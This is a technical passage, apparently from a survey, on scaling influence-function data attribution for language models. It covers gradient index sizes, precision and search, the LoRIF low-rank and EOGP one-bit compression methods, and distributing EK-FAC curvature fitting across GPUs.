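At its fastest, LoGra scores almost 6,500 times as many pairs per second as EK-FAC. A factor of about 100 comes from reading stored gradients instead of recomputing them. The other factor of 64 comes from the larger query batch, which EK-FAC could also use if it compressed its query gradients. At EK-FAC's measured speed, scoring 256 queries against the same billion tokens would take 11,300 GPU-hours.

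Scoring takes little GPU memory because the program doesn't use the model once it has the query gradients. The 14 gigabytes in the table is less than the model's weights would take up in half precision. Most of this memory probably holds the curvature matrices and their inverses.

Faster software is now available. Liu and colleagues timed several libraries on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four H200 GPUs, using K-FAC curvature. With 64 × 64 projection, LogIX processed 32.6 training sequences per second and dattri-LLM 92.2, including the time for gradients, curvature and scoring. The test used only 512 training sequences and one query, so these rates reflect the passes through the model more than the scan of a large index.

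### When reading is faster than recomputing

Grosse and colleagues recomputed gradients because loading full gradients from disk took longer. LoGra stores projected gradients instead, so its results need not contradict that finding.

The timings reported by Li and colleagues imply that their system read stored gradients at about 3 gigabytes per second in its fastest test. At that rate, loading one full 16-gigabyte gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model would take more than five seconds. LogIX needs about 0.11 seconds to compute the gradient of a 512-token sequence, so recomputing a gradient is almost 50 times faster than loading it from disk.

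A projected gradient takes up about 1.6 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the full gradient. Even on Choe and colleagues' slower storage, the program read and scored a stored gradient every 3 milliseconds, about 34 times faster than recomputing it.

With the faster storage, the break-even point is about 0.33 gigabytes per sequence, or a fiftieth of the full gradient. This fraction should be similar for other model sizes, because the times to read and to compute a full gradient both grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The fraction rises with sequence length, because a longer sequence takes more time to process but its gradient is no larger. For sequences of around 25,000 tokens, reading the full gradient would be about as fast as recomputing it, although storing millions of full gradients would still be impractical.

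### Working out the size of an index

The size of an index is the number of sequences, multiplied by the numbers stored per sequence and the bytes per number:

$$\text{size}=N\times D\times b$$

TrackStar stores 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages. At four bytes per number, this comes to

$$365{,}000{,}000\times 65{,}536\times 4\approx 95.7\times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}.$$

Chang and colleagues report 87 terabytes, which matches the calculation if they use binary terabytes. The calculation gives 87.0 binary terabytes, each of which is $2^{40}$ bytes, about 10% more than a trillion.

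The same formula works for two other indexes. For LoGra, the estimate of 11,300 GPU-hours implies about 1.95 million sequences of 512 tokens. Li and colleagues built a LoGra-style index for GPT-2 that keeps one number for every 64 gradient entries. The table uses decimal units.

| Index | Sequences | Numbers per sequence | Bytes per number | Calculated | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar, 8B model | 365 million | 65,536 | 4 | 95.7 TB | 95.7 TB |
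| LoGra, Llama 3 8B | 1.95 million | 393,216 | 4 | 3.1 TB | 3.5 TB |
| LoGra-style, GPT-2 | 233,000 | 1.33 million | 2 | 618 GB | 617 GB |

The LoGra estimate is about 12% too low, perhaps because of extra data in the files or a different number of sequences. The formula doesn't include model size. GPT-2 is more than 60 times smaller than Llama 3 8B, but its index stores over three times as many numbers per sequence because its gradients are compressed much less.

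An index is also far larger than the text it covers. A 512-token sequence takes about 2 kilobytes as text and 1.6 megabytes in LoGra's index, roughly 800 times as much. Splitting the same text into sequences of 2,048 tokens would shrink the index to a quarter of the size, but each score would cover a longer passage.

Choe and colleagues say that storage, not compute, limited them to a billion tokens, and that with a petabyte of disk space they could readily have handled more than 100 billion on the same hardware. An index for 100 billion tokens would fit, at about 350 terabytes, but building and searching it would be slow. They used at most four A100 GPUs, and logging would have kept all four busy for about two months. A full scan on one GPU would then take another week.

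### Numerical precision

Halving the bytes per number halves the size of the index and the time it takes to read. The two-byte formats, FP16 and BF16, keep about two or three significant digits, compared with about seven in full precision. FP16 also turns very small numbers into zero, which can be a problem for gradients. BF16 avoids this because it has a wider range, but it keeps fewer digits.

Saving gradients in two bytes per number is probably safer than computing them in two bytes. Errors in the forward and backward passes can build up from layer to layer, but saving a gradient rounds each number only once. Over hundreds of thousands of numbers, these rounding errors should largely cancel in the dot product, so they should do much less harm than the projection.

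Quirke and colleagues support all the main formats in Bergson but warn that nobody has properly measured how lower gradient precision affects accuracy.

Choe and colleagues describe the benchmark above as half precision, but elsewhere say that they used TF32 for all their large-model experiments to protect the quality of the gradients. TF32 stores numbers in four bytes and rounds them only for multiplication. They probably ran the model in half precision, because its weights would take 32 gigabytes at four bytes each, and logging used only 23 gigabytes with a batch of one. They probably saved the gradients in full precision, because the index takes 3.5 terabytes and would take only about 1.5 at two bytes per number. This assumes that the memory and storage figures come from the same run.

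### Exact scans and approximate search

A full scan computes every score, so it is exact apart from compression error. Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages this way. Bergson also offers approximate nearest-neighbour search through FAISS, a library for searching large collections of vectors. A typical approximate method groups the stored vectors into clusters in advance. For each query, it finds the most promising clusters and scores only the vectors in them.

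Reading only the clusters relevant to a query, a small part of the index, could make a single query much faster. The advantage shrinks for large batches, because different queries use different clusters and together they may require most of the index. A full scan reads each gradient once, however many queries are in the batch.

Approximate search may also work less well for gradients than for text embeddings. It relies on the best matches being clearly closer to the query than everything else, but a typical completion is influenced slightly by many sequences. A researcher could check this by running both searches on a sample of queries and counting how many of the exact top results the approximate search misses. Approximate search also returns only the top of the ranking, so correlating scores over all documents, as Ruis and colleagues did, requires the full scan.

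TrackStar applies part of the preconditioning to the stored gradients and adapts the curvature matrix to each task, so a new task would change the stored vectors and possibly their clusters. LogIX preconditions only the queries, which leaves the stored vectors unchanged. Choe and colleagues considered adding a vector database but kept the simpler files to make it easier to try different algorithms.

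### Changes that require a new index

An index can answer any number of new queries, but only for the model and settings used to build it.

| Change | What the researcher has to recompute |
|---|---|
| New queries or different damping | Query gradients or preconditioning, then scores |
| Additional training sequences | Gradients of the new sequences, and the curvature matrix |
| Fewer layers | Scores only, if the index keeps layers separate |
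| Additional layers | Gradients for those layers, with a new pass over all the data |
| Larger projection or new projection matrices | All gradients |
| Different scaling of the gradients before projection | All gradients |
| New model checkpoint | All gradients and the curvature matrix |

A new checkpoint is probably the most common reason to rebuild the index. If someone mistakenly used an old index with a new model, the program would still produce scores, and nothing in the files would reveal that the gradients being compared came from two different models.

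The projection matrices also have to match. Liu and colleagues generate them from a fixed random seed for each layer, so that gradients from different runs and GPUs remain comparable. If the researcher loses both the seed and the matrices, the index is useless for new queries. Shrinking a random projection is easier than enlarging it, because keeping the same 32 rows and 32 columns of every 64 × 64 block gives a valid 32 × 32 projection without another pass.

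TrackStar has to scale gradients by the optimiser's records before projection, while each number still corresponds to a single weight. Projection mixes the values for different weights, so the scaling cannot be changed exactly afterwards from the stored numbers.

Saving gradients during training avoids a separate logging pass, and dattri-LLM can do this without changes to the training loop. However, the weights change after every optimiser step, so gradients saved at different steps come from slightly different models. They suit attribution methods that follow the course of training, but they cannot replace an index computed from the finished model.

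Rebuilding an index may be cheaper than keeping it. At the cloud prices that Choe and colleagues quote, about $4 an hour for an A100 and $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage, logging gradients for their billion tokens costs around $240 and storing the result costs around $75 a month. If nobody uses the index for more than about three months, keeping it costs more than computing it again.

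## Shrinking the stored index with low-rank factors and one-bit codes

Projecting gradients to more dimensions makes influence scores more accurate, but it also makes the index larger and slower to read. Li and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 with 232,585 training sequences, 487 queries and LoGra's two-sided projection. When they shortened each side of every gradient matrix by a factor of 32, the LDS was 0.137, the index took up 36 GiB, and scoring all the queries took 16 seconds. With a factor of 8, the LDS rose to 0.312, but the index held 16 times as many numbers and took up 575 GiB, and scoring took 211 seconds.

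The projected curvature matrix sets a harder limit, because its size grows with the square of the number of dimensions. GPT-2's largest layers have weight matrices of 768 × 3,072. Reducing both sides by a factor of 8 leaves 36,864 dimensions, and the curvature matrix for one such layer takes 5.4 gigabytes in full precision. A factor of 4 leaves 147,456 dimensions and a matrix of 87 gigabytes, which doesn't fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU even before inversion. The LDS fell from 0.312 to 0.058 when Li and colleagues left out the curvature and used plain dot products to compare the same stored gradients.

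Accuracy doesn't always rise with the number of dimensions. Hu and colleagues cite experiments where it did not, and later work that traced the problem to an interaction with the damping constant.

Two methods from 2026 are designed to get the accuracy of a large projection from a small index. LoRIF (low-rank influence functions), by Li and colleagues, stores each projected gradient as a pair of thin matrices. EOGP (eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection), by Heo and colleagues, chooses the projection directions more carefully and stores one bit for each.

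### Thin factors for each gradient

LoRIF starts with LoGra's projection. For one sequence and one layer, this gives a matrix $X$ with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns. LoRIF approximates it as

$$X\approx UV^{\top},$$

where $U$ has $d_1$ rows, $V$ has $d_2$ rows, and both have only $c$ columns. The index then needs $c(d_1+d_2)$ numbers instead of $d_1d_2$. Grosse and colleagues' rank-32 compression uses the same idea for queries, but LoRIF applies it to the training gradients, usually with $c=1$.

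For the 768 × 3,072 layers and a shortening factor of 4, $d_1=192$ and $d_2=768$. The full projected gradient has 147,456 entries, while its rank-1 factors have 192 + 768 = 960, about 154 times fewer. Over the whole model, the factors reduce storage per sequence 144-fold, from 5.3 million numbers to 36,864, which take up 74 kilobytes at two bytes each.

The program finds the factors by power iteration. For rank 1, it multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, and repeats this until the vector lines up with the matrix's largest component. Li and colleagues used eight rounds and found that more did not help. The dot product between a query gradient and a training gradient then reduces to

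$$(u_q^{\top}u_z)(v_q^{\top}v_z),$$

which takes about 960 multiplications in this layer instead of 147,456.

On GPT-2, a rank-1 approximation captures only about 30% of the squared size of the projected gradients in the feed-forward layers and 38% in the attention layers. The shares are almost the same for OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, but are 55% and 74% for Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion. Li and colleagues warn that the higher shares may reflect differences in architecture, data or projection, so they don't show that gradients become easier to compress as models grow.

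### Inverting the curvature without building the matrix

LoRIF also avoids the large curvature matrix. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the projected training gradients, so the layer's curvature matrix is $Z^{\top}Z$. A truncated SVD keeps only the $r$ largest singular values of $Z$, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_r$, and the corresponding right singular vectors, $v_1,\dots,v_r$. The curvature matrix is then approximately $V_r\Sigma_r^2V_r^{\top}$, where $V_r$ has these vectors as its columns and $\Sigma_r$ is the diagonal matrix of these singular values.

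The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, then gives

$$\big(V_r\Sigma_r^2V_r^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}=\frac{1}{\lambda}I-\frac{1}{\lambda^2}V_r\Big(\Sigma_r^{-2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}I\Big)^{-1}V_r^{\top}.$$

The only matrix left to invert on the right is diagonal, which takes one division per entry. The influence score becomes

$$s(z)\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\,g_q^{\top}g_z-\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda(\lambda+\sigma_i^2)}\,(v_i^{\top}g_q)(v_i^{\top}g_z).$$

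The first term is a plain dot product, which gives every direction the weight $1/\lambda$. The sum then lowers the weight of each of the $r$ strongest directions to its value in the full formula. For example, with $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma_i^2=100$, the weight drops from 1 to $1-100/101=1/101$.

Directions beyond the first $r$ keep the weight $1/\lambda$, as if they had no curvature. For $\lambda=1$, this is almost right for a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01, whose correct weight is 0.99, but it is twice the correct weight for a direction with an eigenvalue of 1. Truncation is safe when the missing eigenvalues are small compared with the damping. Li and colleagues set LoRIF's damping to a tenth of the average of the leading eigenvalues, while LoGra uses a tenth of the average of all of them. Averaging only the leading eigenvalues gives a larger damping, which probably makes LoRIF less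 sensitive to truncation.

Memory use falls by a factor of $D/r$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With $r = 4{,}096$ directions, a 2.4-gigabyte matrix replaces the 87-gigabyte one. The program computes the directions once, rebuilding the gradients from their stored factors a batch at a time so that all of $Z$ never has to fit in memory at once.

On GPT-2, the strongest tenth of the directions account for less than half of the squared size of $Z$. The scores lose less accuracy than this suggests, because the correction for a weak direction is small and training gradients are short along it. With a shortening factor of 16, the LDS was 0.214 with LoGra's full curvature matrix and 0.208 with 2,048 directions. The number of directions matters more in a larger space. With a factor of 4 and gradients stored in full, raising $r$ from 4,096 to 16,384 increased the LDS from 0.353 to 0.388.

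### Results on GPT-2

The main test compares predictions with the results of models retrained on 100 random halves of WikiText-103. The results for each half are averaged over five training runs. The times cover reading the index and scoring all 487 queries on one H200 GPU. Each LDS has a 95% margin of error of about 0.01.

| Method | Shortening factor | Rank stored | LDS | Index size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
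| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | none | full | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra | 8 | full | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 16 | full | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 s |
| LoGra | 32 | full | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16.4 s |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |

(EK-FAC's 2.1 GiB holds only its curvature factors.)

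At low and medium accuracy, LoRIF matches LoGra with an index about nine times smaller. To beat LoGra's best result, however, LoRIF has to store 32 components per gradient, which saves only 11% of the disk space and makes scoring 36% slower. The extra accuracy comes from projecting to four times as many dimensions, which LoGra could not do because of the curvature matrix.

Rank-1 storage saves time mainly by reducing reading. In a separate breakdown with 1,000 queries and a shortening factor of 8, LoGra took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. Rank-1 factors cut the loading time about fortyfold and the total to 11 seconds, and truncating the curvature cut the total further to 7 seconds. The paper's ablation used the same shortening factor and fewer queries, yet it reports 72.7 seconds for rank-1 factors with the full curvature matrix, much longer than the 11 seconds in the breakdown.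 Both times are far below 211 seconds, but the difference between them leaves some doubt about how much of the speedup comes from the factors alone.

Li and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test, which is rare for language models. They trained GPT-2 on only 1,024 sequences, removed 50 of them one at a time, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in all. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, compared with 0.365 for LoGra. The results show that LoRIF's high-storage rank-32 setting can order both single sequences and large groups, but they provide little evidence about rank-1 indexes.

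### Why more dimensions at rank 1 beat fewer stored in full

With a shortening factor of 4 and 4,096 curvature directions, switching to rank-1 storage and changing nothing else shrinks the index from 2,298 GiB to 16.6 GiB but lowers the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207. Reaching that size by projection alone lowers the LDS further. FactGraSS, the sparse projection described earlier, had an LDS of only 0.097 at the same index size.

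The difference arises because doubling both sides of a projected gradient quadruples its dimensions and the space needed to store it in full, but only doubles the space needed for rank-1 factors. In GPT-2's largest layers, a LoGra projection with a shortening factor of 32 stores 2,304 numbers for 2,304 dimensions, while LoRIF with a factor of 4 stores 960 numbers for 147,456 dimensions.

Li and colleagues explain that extra dimensions widen the space in which the method compares gradients, whereas a higher rank only improves the copy of each gradient within that space. Extra dimensions also reduce the noise from random projection. Two unrelated gradients should have a cosine similarity near zero, but after projection to $D$ dimensions its size is typically around $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is about 0.02 for 2,304 dimensions and 0.003 for 147,456. Similarly, Hu and colleagues prove that the error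 is at most a fraction of the product of the two gradients' lengths, whatever the size of the score itself. A small true score can therefore be lost in the noise. Since most sequences have little influence on any one query, reducing this noise probably helps more than keeping the weaker components of each gradient.

The argument no longer holds when $D$ can't grow any further. Li and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the largest projection the hardware can handle and raising the rank only if the scores are still too inaccurate. On GPT-2, the full gradients at a shortening factor of 4 reached an LDS of 0.388 with 16,384 curvature directions, close to EK-FAC's 0.394. At that setting, projection barely reduces accuracy, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from storing each gradient at low rank.

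### OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B

For the two larger models, Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score. They trained on each query's top sequences as a single batch and tuned the learning rate by hand, so the scores are not comparable between the models or with those of Chang and colleagues. The candidates were 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. The 1,000 queries for each model were its own answers to sampled prompts.

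| Model and method | Shortening factor | Tail-patch score | Index size | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 128 | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 128 | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 16 | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 512 | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 256 | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 64 | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

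All the LoRIF indexes here use rank 1. When LoRIF and LoGra use the same projection on OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's index is 20 times smaller and its score is slightly lower. With a shortening factor of 16, LoRIF uses 64 times as many dimensions as LoGra, stores well under half as much data, and scores 1.8 times as high.

Tail-patch scores don't measure how well a method would predict retraining. Li and colleagues also had a language model rate the relevance of the top-ranked example for each query on a scale from 1 to 5. LoRIF averaged 3.04 to LoGra's 2.49 on OLMo-3-7B, and 2.91 to 2.24 on Apertus-70B. At least half of the comparisons were ties. Relevance differs from influence, as the comparison of TrackStar with text search showed, but a researcher who reads the top results would probably find LoRIF's more useful. Nobody has yet tested LoRIF on a full pretraining corpus.

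### The best directions for unknown queries

LoRIF takes its first set of directions at random. Heo and colleagues asked which directions would be best if the index has room for only $k$ numbers per sequence and nobody knows the future queries. They begin by splitting the preconditioning evenly between the two gradients, as TrackStar does:

$$\tilde g=(G+\lambda I)^{-1/2}g,\qquad s(z)=\tilde g_q^{\top}\tilde g_z.$$

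This step, called half-whitening, turns the influence score into an ordinary dot product. Any linear method that stores $k$ numbers effectively replaces $\tilde g_z$ with $R\tilde g_z$, where $R$ is a matrix of rank at most $k$, so the error in the score is $\tilde g_q^{\top}(I-R)\tilde g_z$.

Without knowing the query, one can prepare for the worst one. Among all half-whitened queries of length 1, the largest error comes from the query that points along the missing part, $(I-R)\tilde g_z$, and the error equals the length of that part. Averaging the squared error over the training sequences gives

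$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|\tilde g_q\|\le 1}\big|\tilde g_q^{\top}(I-R)\tilde g_z\big|^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big\|(I-R)\tilde g_z\big\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error in reconstructing the half-whitened training gradients from $k$ numbers. PCA minimises this error, so the best summary to store is the first $k$ principal components. The remaining error is the sum of the eigenvalues of the components left out.

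The proof depends on its definition of the best summary, which treats every query direction as equally likely. A researcher who knows that all future queries will concern arithmetic could choose better directions. The definition also averages over the training sequences, so rare kinds of documents have little effect on the result, and their gradients may lie mostly outside the leading components. This could matter when a query concerns a fact that only a few documents mention.

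### A two-stage approximation through EK-FAC

PCA on full gradients is impossible for a large model, so EOGP approximates it separately for each weight matrix:

1. Rotate the gradient into the EK-FAC eigenvectors, keep the $m$ coordinates with the largest corrected eigenvalues, and divide each one by the square root of its eigenvalue plus the damping. For the OLMo 2 models, $m$ is 262,144.
2. Run PCA on these coordinates for a sample of training sequences, and keep the first $k$ components, from 256 to 8,192 in the tests.

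In its first stage, EOGP ranks pairs of directions, one from each side of the matrix, using the corrected eigenvalue that EK-FAC has for each pair. This avoids the weakness of LoGra's PCA option, which chooses the directions for each side separately.

The second stage is needed because the EK-FAC eigenvectors come from separate statistics for a layer's inputs and its output gradients, so they ignore correlations between the resulting coordinates. PCA uses those correlations. Heo and colleagues prove that the corrected directions reconstruct the gradients used in the fit at least as well as the $k$ leading EK-FAC directions do. On OLMo 2 7B, the correction improved agreement with the top of the EK-FAC ranking at every storage budget they compared.

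A direct PCA on 262,144 coordinates would need a matrix of almost 69 billion entries. The program instead computes the dot products between the 10,000 sampled conversations, which fit in a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, and recovers the principal components from that matrix.

### One sign bit per coordinate

EOGP stores only the sign of each of the $k$ coordinates, together with one scale $\alpha$ per weight matrix. The scale is the average absolute value of the coordinates, which minimises the squared error for a given set of signs. The query gradient goes through the same projection but keeps its full precision. If $b$ is the list of stored signs and $\tilde q$ the projected query gradient, the score is

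$$s(z)\approx\sum_{\text{weight matrices}}\alpha\;\tilde q^{\top}b.$$

As an example, take a single matrix with $k=4$, the query $\tilde q=(2,-1,1,1)$ and two training sequences:

| | Coordinates | Scale | Signs | Exact score | One-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | (0.6, −0.4, 0.7, −0.3) | 0.5 | (+, −, +, −) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Sequence B | (1.7, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | (+, +, −, +) | 3.3 | 0.5 |

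For Sequence A, the one-bit score is $0.5\times(2+1+1-1)=1.5$, fairly close to the exact value. Sequence B should rank higher, but its score falls from 3.3 to 0.5. Nearly all its influence comes from one large coordinate, and the code gives the three tiny coordinates the same weight as the large one. Sign codes therefore work best when the coordinates have similar magnitudes. With thousands of coordinates, many of the errors also cancel.

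Heo and colleagues suggest that half-whitening helps because it evens out the magnitudes. To test how much sign codes change the scores from different indexes, they computed GPT-2 influence scores with 16-bit and one-bit storage at the same number of dimensions. The table gives the median correlation between the two sets of scores for three sizes of one-bit code per sequence.

| Method | 12 KB | 24 KB | 96 KB |
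|---|---|---|---|
| EOGP | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| LoRIF | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.822 |
| LoGra, random directions | 0.604 | 0.447 | 0.086 |
| LoGra, PCA directions | 0.750 | 0.570 | −0.355 |
| GraSS | 0.330 | 0.079 | −0.205 |

An engineer therefore can't simply round an existing LoGra index to one bit. LoGra applies the inverse curvature after the rounding, which may magnify the rounding errors in the flat directions. This would also explain why LoGra's correlations get worse as the projection grows and includes more flat directions.

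*QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) had already used one-bit gradients to select fine-tuning data. It compressed the gradient store of LESS, which compares LoRA gradients without a curvature matrix. Going from 16 bits to one reduced the store for about 270,000 examples from 16.54 GB to 1.03 GB. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the top-ranked 5% of the examples, had an average benchmark score of 66.2 with 16-bit gradients and 65.9 with one-bit gradients, compared with 64.7 when the examples were chosen at random. The results varied by one or two points between runs, so this test could hardly have detected a moderate loss of accuracy.

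*QLESS* also shows why two bits can be worse than one. The usual method scales the numbers by the largest absolute value and rounds each to the nearest level. With two bits, the levels are −1, 0 and 1, so every number whose absolute value is less than half the largest becomes zero. For 8,192 normally distributed numbers, that is about 95% of them. A sign code has no zero level, so it keeps some information about every number. Ananta and colleagues found that scaling by the average absolute value reduced the problem.

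### Tests of EOGP

On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues compared EOGP with LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF at five index sizes, from 12 to 1,536 kilobytes per sequence. They used the smaller WikiText-2 dataset and models retrained on 100 random halves of it. At 96 kilobytes, EOGP had a higher LDS than any of the other compressed methods had at 1,536. At 384 kilobytes, its LDS came close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, whose gradients take 162 megabytes each. Retraining without the sequences that EOGP ranked highest also raised the model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next token) more than retraining without those chosen by the other compressed methods.

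At the larger index sizes, EOGP also had the highest LDS when every method stored 16-bit numbers, so its advantage doesn't come only from the sign codes. The comparison with LoRIF is less certain, because Heo and colleagues wrote their own version of it and kept only 256 curvature directions. Li and colleagues kept between 1,024 and 16,384 in their main GPT-2 tests, though with a much larger training set. A better-tuned LoRIF might narrow the gap.

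The larger tests used fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and compared each method's rankings with those of uncompressed EK-FAC, a stand-in for retraining. At equal index sizes, EOGP matched the EK-FAC rankings better than the other methods did, especially when the indexes were small. With less than 16 kilobytes per example, it was competitive with LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF indexes more than 100 times that size. On the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement was still rising at the largest size tested, so even EOGP's largest index lost some of the information in the EK-FAC scores.

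This reference could favour EOGP, which takes its first set of directions from EK-FAC. Heo and colleagues tested for this on the 7-billion-parameter model by giving LoGra and GraSS the same EK-FAC half-whitening before projection. EOGP stayed well ahead, and LoGra and GraSS generally did worse with the half-whitening than without it. Heo and colleagues did not run the same test for LoRIF.

The ranking task was also easier than a real search. Each query had 1,000 candidates, so the top 20 made up 2% of the list. In an index of 10 million sequences, they would make up 0.0002%, and small errors in the scores of many irrelevant sequences could push the relevant ones out of the top 20, as happened to TRAK in Chang and colleagues' tests.

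### The storage that all sequences share

EOGP keeps 2,048 coordinates per weight matrix, which take 256 bytes for the signs and two for the scale. The 32-billion-parameter model has 448 weight matrices, so each sequence takes 115.6 kilobytes, about 540,000 times less than its full gradient. The codes for a million sequences take 116 gigabytes.

These figures leave out the matrices that convert the first-stage coordinates into principal components. Each matrix takes about 1.07 gigabytes, or 481 gigabytes for the whole model. The codes take up more space than these shared matrices only when there are more than about 4.2 million sequences. LoRIF also has shared curvature directions, but they are smaller. For OLMo-3-7B with a shortening factor of 16, they take roughly 26 gigabytes in full precision, compared with 647 GiB for the index.

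Using fewer coordinates shrinks both the codes and the shared matrices that EOGP stores. For 2.2 million sequences and a model like OLMo 2 7B, 2,048 coordinates per matrix would take 127 gigabytes for the codes and 240 for the shared matrices. With 256 coordinates, the codes would take 17 gigabytes and the shared matrices 30. For larger codes, Heo and colleagues offer a variant called EOGP-R, which replaces the PCA step with a fast random transform. EOGP-R doesn't have to store a matrix for this transform, but the directions are no longer the best ones for a given number of coordinates.

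The shared matrices also slow down small batches of queries. On the 32-billion-parameter model, scoring 100 queries against 1,000 stored sequences took 60 seconds on one B200 GPU, not counting the computation of the query gradients. Loading the matrices probably took most of that time, since reading 481 gigabytes in 60 seconds requires 8 gigabytes per second. If so, a single query would take almost as long as the whole batch.

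## Fitting curvature and computing gradients across many GPUs

The GPUs have to hold the model, and for EK-FAC also its curvature factors, before anyone can build an index or run a shared pass. A model with 111 billion weights takes up 222 gigabytes in half precision, more than an H200 (141 gigabytes) or a B200 (183 gigabytes) can hold. Full-sized EK-FAC factors take up several times as much memory as the weights, so they can be too large for one GPU even when the weights fit easily.

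### The size of the EK-FAC factors

For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, Grosse and colleagues give the memory overhead per weight, counting both eigenvector matrices and the corrected eigenvalues, as

$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP}=\frac{M}{P}+\frac{P}{M}+1.$$

The overhead is lowest, at 3, for a square layer. Feed-forward layers are usually several times as wide on one side as the other. For the 4,096 × 16,384 matrix used in earlier examples, the overhead is 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25.

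| | Numbers | Size in full precision |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the layer | 67 million | 0.27 GB |
| Eigenvectors, 4,096 side | 17 million | 0.07 GB |
| Eigenvectors, 16,384 side | 268 million | 1.07 GB |
| Corrected eigenvalues | 67 million | 0.27 GB |

For a model with 64 matrices of this size, the factors take up 90 gigabytes, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for its feed-forward weights in half precision.

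Ruis and colleagues had to estimate about 70 billion numbers for their 7-billion-parameter model and about 320 billion for their 35-billion-parameter model. In full precision, these take up 280 gigabytes and 1.3 terabytes, so holding them requires four and sixteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. The counts amount to nine or ten numbers per weight, well above the 5.25 in the example. They may include the covariance matrices used to compute the eigenvectors. Including them in the example would raise its overhead to 9.5.

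### Splitting a layer into blocks

For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues made the factors smaller with a further approximation. They split each layer's inputs into two equal groups, did the same with its outputs, and ignored correlations between the groups. Each covariance matrix then has two smaller blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the program finds each block's eigenvectors separately.

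With $O$ blocks, the eigenvectors take up $(M^2+P^2)/O$ numbers. The work of computing them falls faster, by a factor of $O^2$, because it grows with the cube of a matrix's width. The number of corrected eigenvalues stays the same. For the 4,096 × 16,384 matrix:

| Blocks | Numbers stored per weight | Work to find the eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.13 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1/16 |

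The blocks' eigenvectors together still cover every direction in the layer, and EK-FAC still fits an eigenvalue to each eigenvector, but the eigenvectors are less well chosen. The groups presumably follow the arbitrary numbering of the neurons, so two strongly correlated inputs can end up in different groups. Even so, little was lost in the GPT-2 test described earlier.

An implementation has to keep the blocks separate to get the full reduction in computation and storage. Ruis and colleagues put their blocks back into a matrix of the original size, with zeros elsewhere, to avoid changing the rest of their code. The block structure still made the eigendecomposition easier, but the stored factors did not shrink.

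### Fitting the factors on several GPUs

Fitting EK-FAC takes three steps:

1. Run a sample of the training data through the model and add up two covariance matrices for each layer, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of both matrices.
3. Run the sample through the model again, rotate each sequence's gradient into the eigenvectors, and average the squares of its entries. These averages are the corrected eigenvalues.

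To compute the gradients in steps 1 and 3, the program draws a next token at every position from the model's own predictions and uses that token instead of the one in the text. Grosse and colleagues explain that using the real tokens would give a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, with less favourable properties. Because it uses sampled tokens, the fit cannot share a backward pass with the scoring of training sequences. TrackStar uses the empirical Fisher, according to Quirke and colleagues, so it can take its curvature from the training gradients.

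Step 3 also corrects an error in step 1, which treats the tokens of a sequence as independent. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the eigenvalue in a given direction would be 512 times that of a single token if the tokens' contributions were independent, and 512² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues expect directions related to grammar to be closer to the first case and those related to a text's topic closer to the second, so no single rescaling can fix the error. Step 3 uses the gradient of the whole sequence, so it gets the size of the eigenvalue right in each direction, but it can't correct the directions.

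Steps 1 and 3 are easy to divide among GPUs because both produce sums. Each GPU processes its own share of the sample, then the GPUs add their totals. For the example layer, they exchange 285 million numbers after step 1 and 67 million after step 3, whatever the sample size. Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 100,000 documents.

This simple scheme requires every GPU to hold every layer's covariance matrices. Bergson instead divides the curvature factors among the GPUs, which Quirke and colleagues say leaves memory for larger batches. The GPUs should then need to communicate more often, since each one processes text that contributes to matrices stored on other GPUs.

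In step 2, the layers are independent, so different GPUs can work on different layers without communicating. But a matrix 16,384 wide takes about 64 times as much computation as one 4,096 wide, so giving each GPU the same number of matrices could leave most GPUs idle. Splitting the layers into blocks also helps balance the work, because it produces more jobs of smaller size. Each GPU then needs a copy of the eigenvectors it will use in step 3.

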